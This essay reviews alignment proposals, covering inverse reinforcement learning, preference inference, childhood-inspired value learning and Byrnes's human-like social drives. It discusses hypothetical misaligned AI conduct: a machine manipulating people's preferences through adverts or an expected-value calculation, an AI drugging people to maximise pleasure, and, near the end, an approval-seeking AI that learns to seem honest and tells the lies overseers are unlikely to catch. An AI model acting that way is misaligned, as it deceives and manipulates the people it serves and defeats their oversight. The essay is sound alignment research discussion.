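A machine that correctly infers someone's goal does not automatically have a reason to help. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how inverse reinforcement learning is meant to supply that reason by having the machine adopt the person's inferred reward function as its own. This can go wrong even if the inference is correct. If a robot sees Christian reaching for a coffee cup, he wants it to get the coffee for him, but a robot that copied his goal too literally would get the coffee for itself.

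Even young children seem able to work out what someone is trying to do and to want to help. Christian cites the psychologist Felix Warneken, who found that eighteen-month-olds will spontaneously help an adult who can't reach something or who has no free hand to open a door. But someone can be good at working out what people are trying to do without wanting to help them, as a pickpocket is.

A machine can use the same reading of attention to help a person or to sell her something. If a camera in a shop shows that a customer keeps looking at the price of a kettle, a system designed to help her could suggest a cheaper one, while a system designed to sell her that kettle could display its price in smaller type. More accurate gaze tracking would make both systems more effective.

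*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that understanding people and wanting to help them may be more closely linked than this. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another in social situations, and that doing what others would prefer, even strangers, often feels good in itself. If so, making AI better at simulating people might also do much to align it. But swindlers also need to simulate their victims well. In humans, the pleasure of helping may come from separate drives that a machine would lack unless its designers supplied them.

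Even a machine that tries to serve someone's wants could end up manipulating her. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They define overriding someone's preferences as putting her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. But her behaviour also fits the explanation that she wants the product whenever she has seen the advert, so the machine can't tell whether it has manipulated her without first working out what she wants.

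Uncertainty about what she wants can even lead a machine to manipulate her. Suppose her life now scores 10 by her real preferences. The machine could change her so that she pursued something very easy to get. Her life would then score 8 by her original preferences, but 500 if the changed wants counted as her real ones. If the machine assigned only a 1% chance to their counting, the expected score for changing her would be 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8, or about 12.9. That is more than 10, so the machine would change her, despite assigning a 99% chance that this went against what she wanted.

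### Learning values as children do

A child can also know exactly what their parents want and not care. Most children still grow up sharing many of their parents' values, so some writers have looked to childhood for ways to align AI. The proposals by Gordon Seidoh Worley and Gopnik give no role to shared attention. Byrnes gives a role to eye contact, but not to two people attending to the same object.

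Worley's *Endogenous Alignment* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes growing up as a move from external to internal control. Adults use rewards and punishments to teach children, from about the age of one, to say "please" and not to hit. By adulthood, people are supposed to control themselves, at first mostly through fear, shame or guilt. Ideally, they come to be in harmony with what is expected of them and need no correction. Worley considers current training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, to be a weak form of external control. In his view, models have no motive to stay aligned, lack the instincts that make children want to be loved, and don't keep learning from experience as people do. He believes that AI far more capable than people won't be safe without internal control, but he provides no evidence for this.

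One commenter objected that this account starts too late. Until about eighteen months, the commenter argued, a baby's brain mostly models the baby and her caregiver as a single acting unit. From the baby's point of view, screaming brings food and raising her arms lifts her into the air. Later lessons about behaviour build on what she learned this way, whereas a language model first learns about the world from text and is only afterwards trained how to behave. The commenter suspects this makes the results less stable, and Worley agreed that he had missed something important.

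The idea is plausible for young babies, who can do little without help, but eighteen months seems late. Twelve-month-olds point out objects that an adult has lost track of, which suggests that they already distinguish the adult's knowledge from their own. The comment also concerns who gets things done and doesn't mention shared attention. Someone who holds the rich view could add that shared attention helps babies separate themselves from their caregivers, since two people can look at the same toy and react differently.

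Another commenter thought Worley overrated reward and punishment. Children imitate their parents, and a child with a violent parent may learn violence even if she is punished for it. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *We successfully chisel out aligned kids because we understand their inductive biases* goes further, arguing that children end up fairly similar to their parents without deliberate teaching. If so, copying the way parents train children might achieve little in a machine that doesn't start out like a child.

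Gopnik is less concerned with control. She points out that caregivers have always had to raise independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. A good carer extends her interests to include the child's, without expecting anything in return. Gopnik suggests that if AI systems ever become truly autonomous, people will have to care for them and help them create their own goals. This proposal is for future systems, because she regards today's AI as a cultural technology rather than an intelligence, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025).

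One objection is that many alignment researchers fear an AI with its own goals. Parents can safely let a child reject some of their values, partly because one child has limited power and shares most human drives from birth. An AI may have much more power and may not share those drives. It is also unclear who would be caring for whom. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe care as asymmetrical, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks. By that description, a very capable AI would be the carer. Christian considers this arrangement and notes that good carers, especially of children, often have to refuse requests. A machine that simply adopted people's goals would have no basis for refusing them.

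*Alignment is social* more broadly criticizes methods that try to elicit each person's preferences. It argues that human societies have always had to get self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others, and that these methods lack a well-founded theory of how societies do this. Reading attention has the same limitation. At best, the woman's gaze shows what she wants, and she may not want to leave enough hot water for the man across the table.

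Byrnes makes the most detailed proposal. In his 2024 account, when innate brain circuits detect another person, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily feelings, so any feeling it represents at that moment is probably the other person's. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and so is an enemy's displeasure. Someone who makes eye contact is also thinking about the person she is looking at, so that person comes to want her to feel good about him in particular. Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked comes from this.

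The circuits can respond only to how another person seems to feel, not directly to what she sees. If she is looking at a saxophone, they can't use that information, because they don't represent concepts like saxophones. Hamilton's (2015) review of research on direct gaze offers some independent support for the role of eye contact. It reports that direct gaze quickly arouses people and engages brain regions linked to the self and to theory of mind, though the effects depend strongly on context. This is compatible with Byrnes's circuit but doesn't test it, and he calls his specific examples speculative.

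In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers building two social drives into a future AI that learns as the brain does. One would reward the AI when people felt good, and the other when people felt good about the AI. He would leave out the hostile versions. He would also reward the AI for paying attention to people, and use face and speech detectors to direct its attention. Watching videos could develop the first drive, but the second would need live conversation, since people in a video aren't thinking about the AI.

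Byrnes raises serious objections to his own plan. An AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and drug them. It might also care about the wrong things, such as the welfare of teddy bears. The desire for approval is supposed to prevent the worst of this by making the AI respect people's wishes and take pride in honesty. But in humans that desire may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a far more powerful AI would not face. Byrnes thinks pride in honesty could survive that imbalance of power, but only in the right setup. He leans towards building on a dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth.

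Nobody has tested the plan. One of its problems would get worse if the AI were good at reading attention. Byrnes expects that an AI seeking approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. If it could also see what people had checked and overlooked, it would know which lies they were unlikely to catch.
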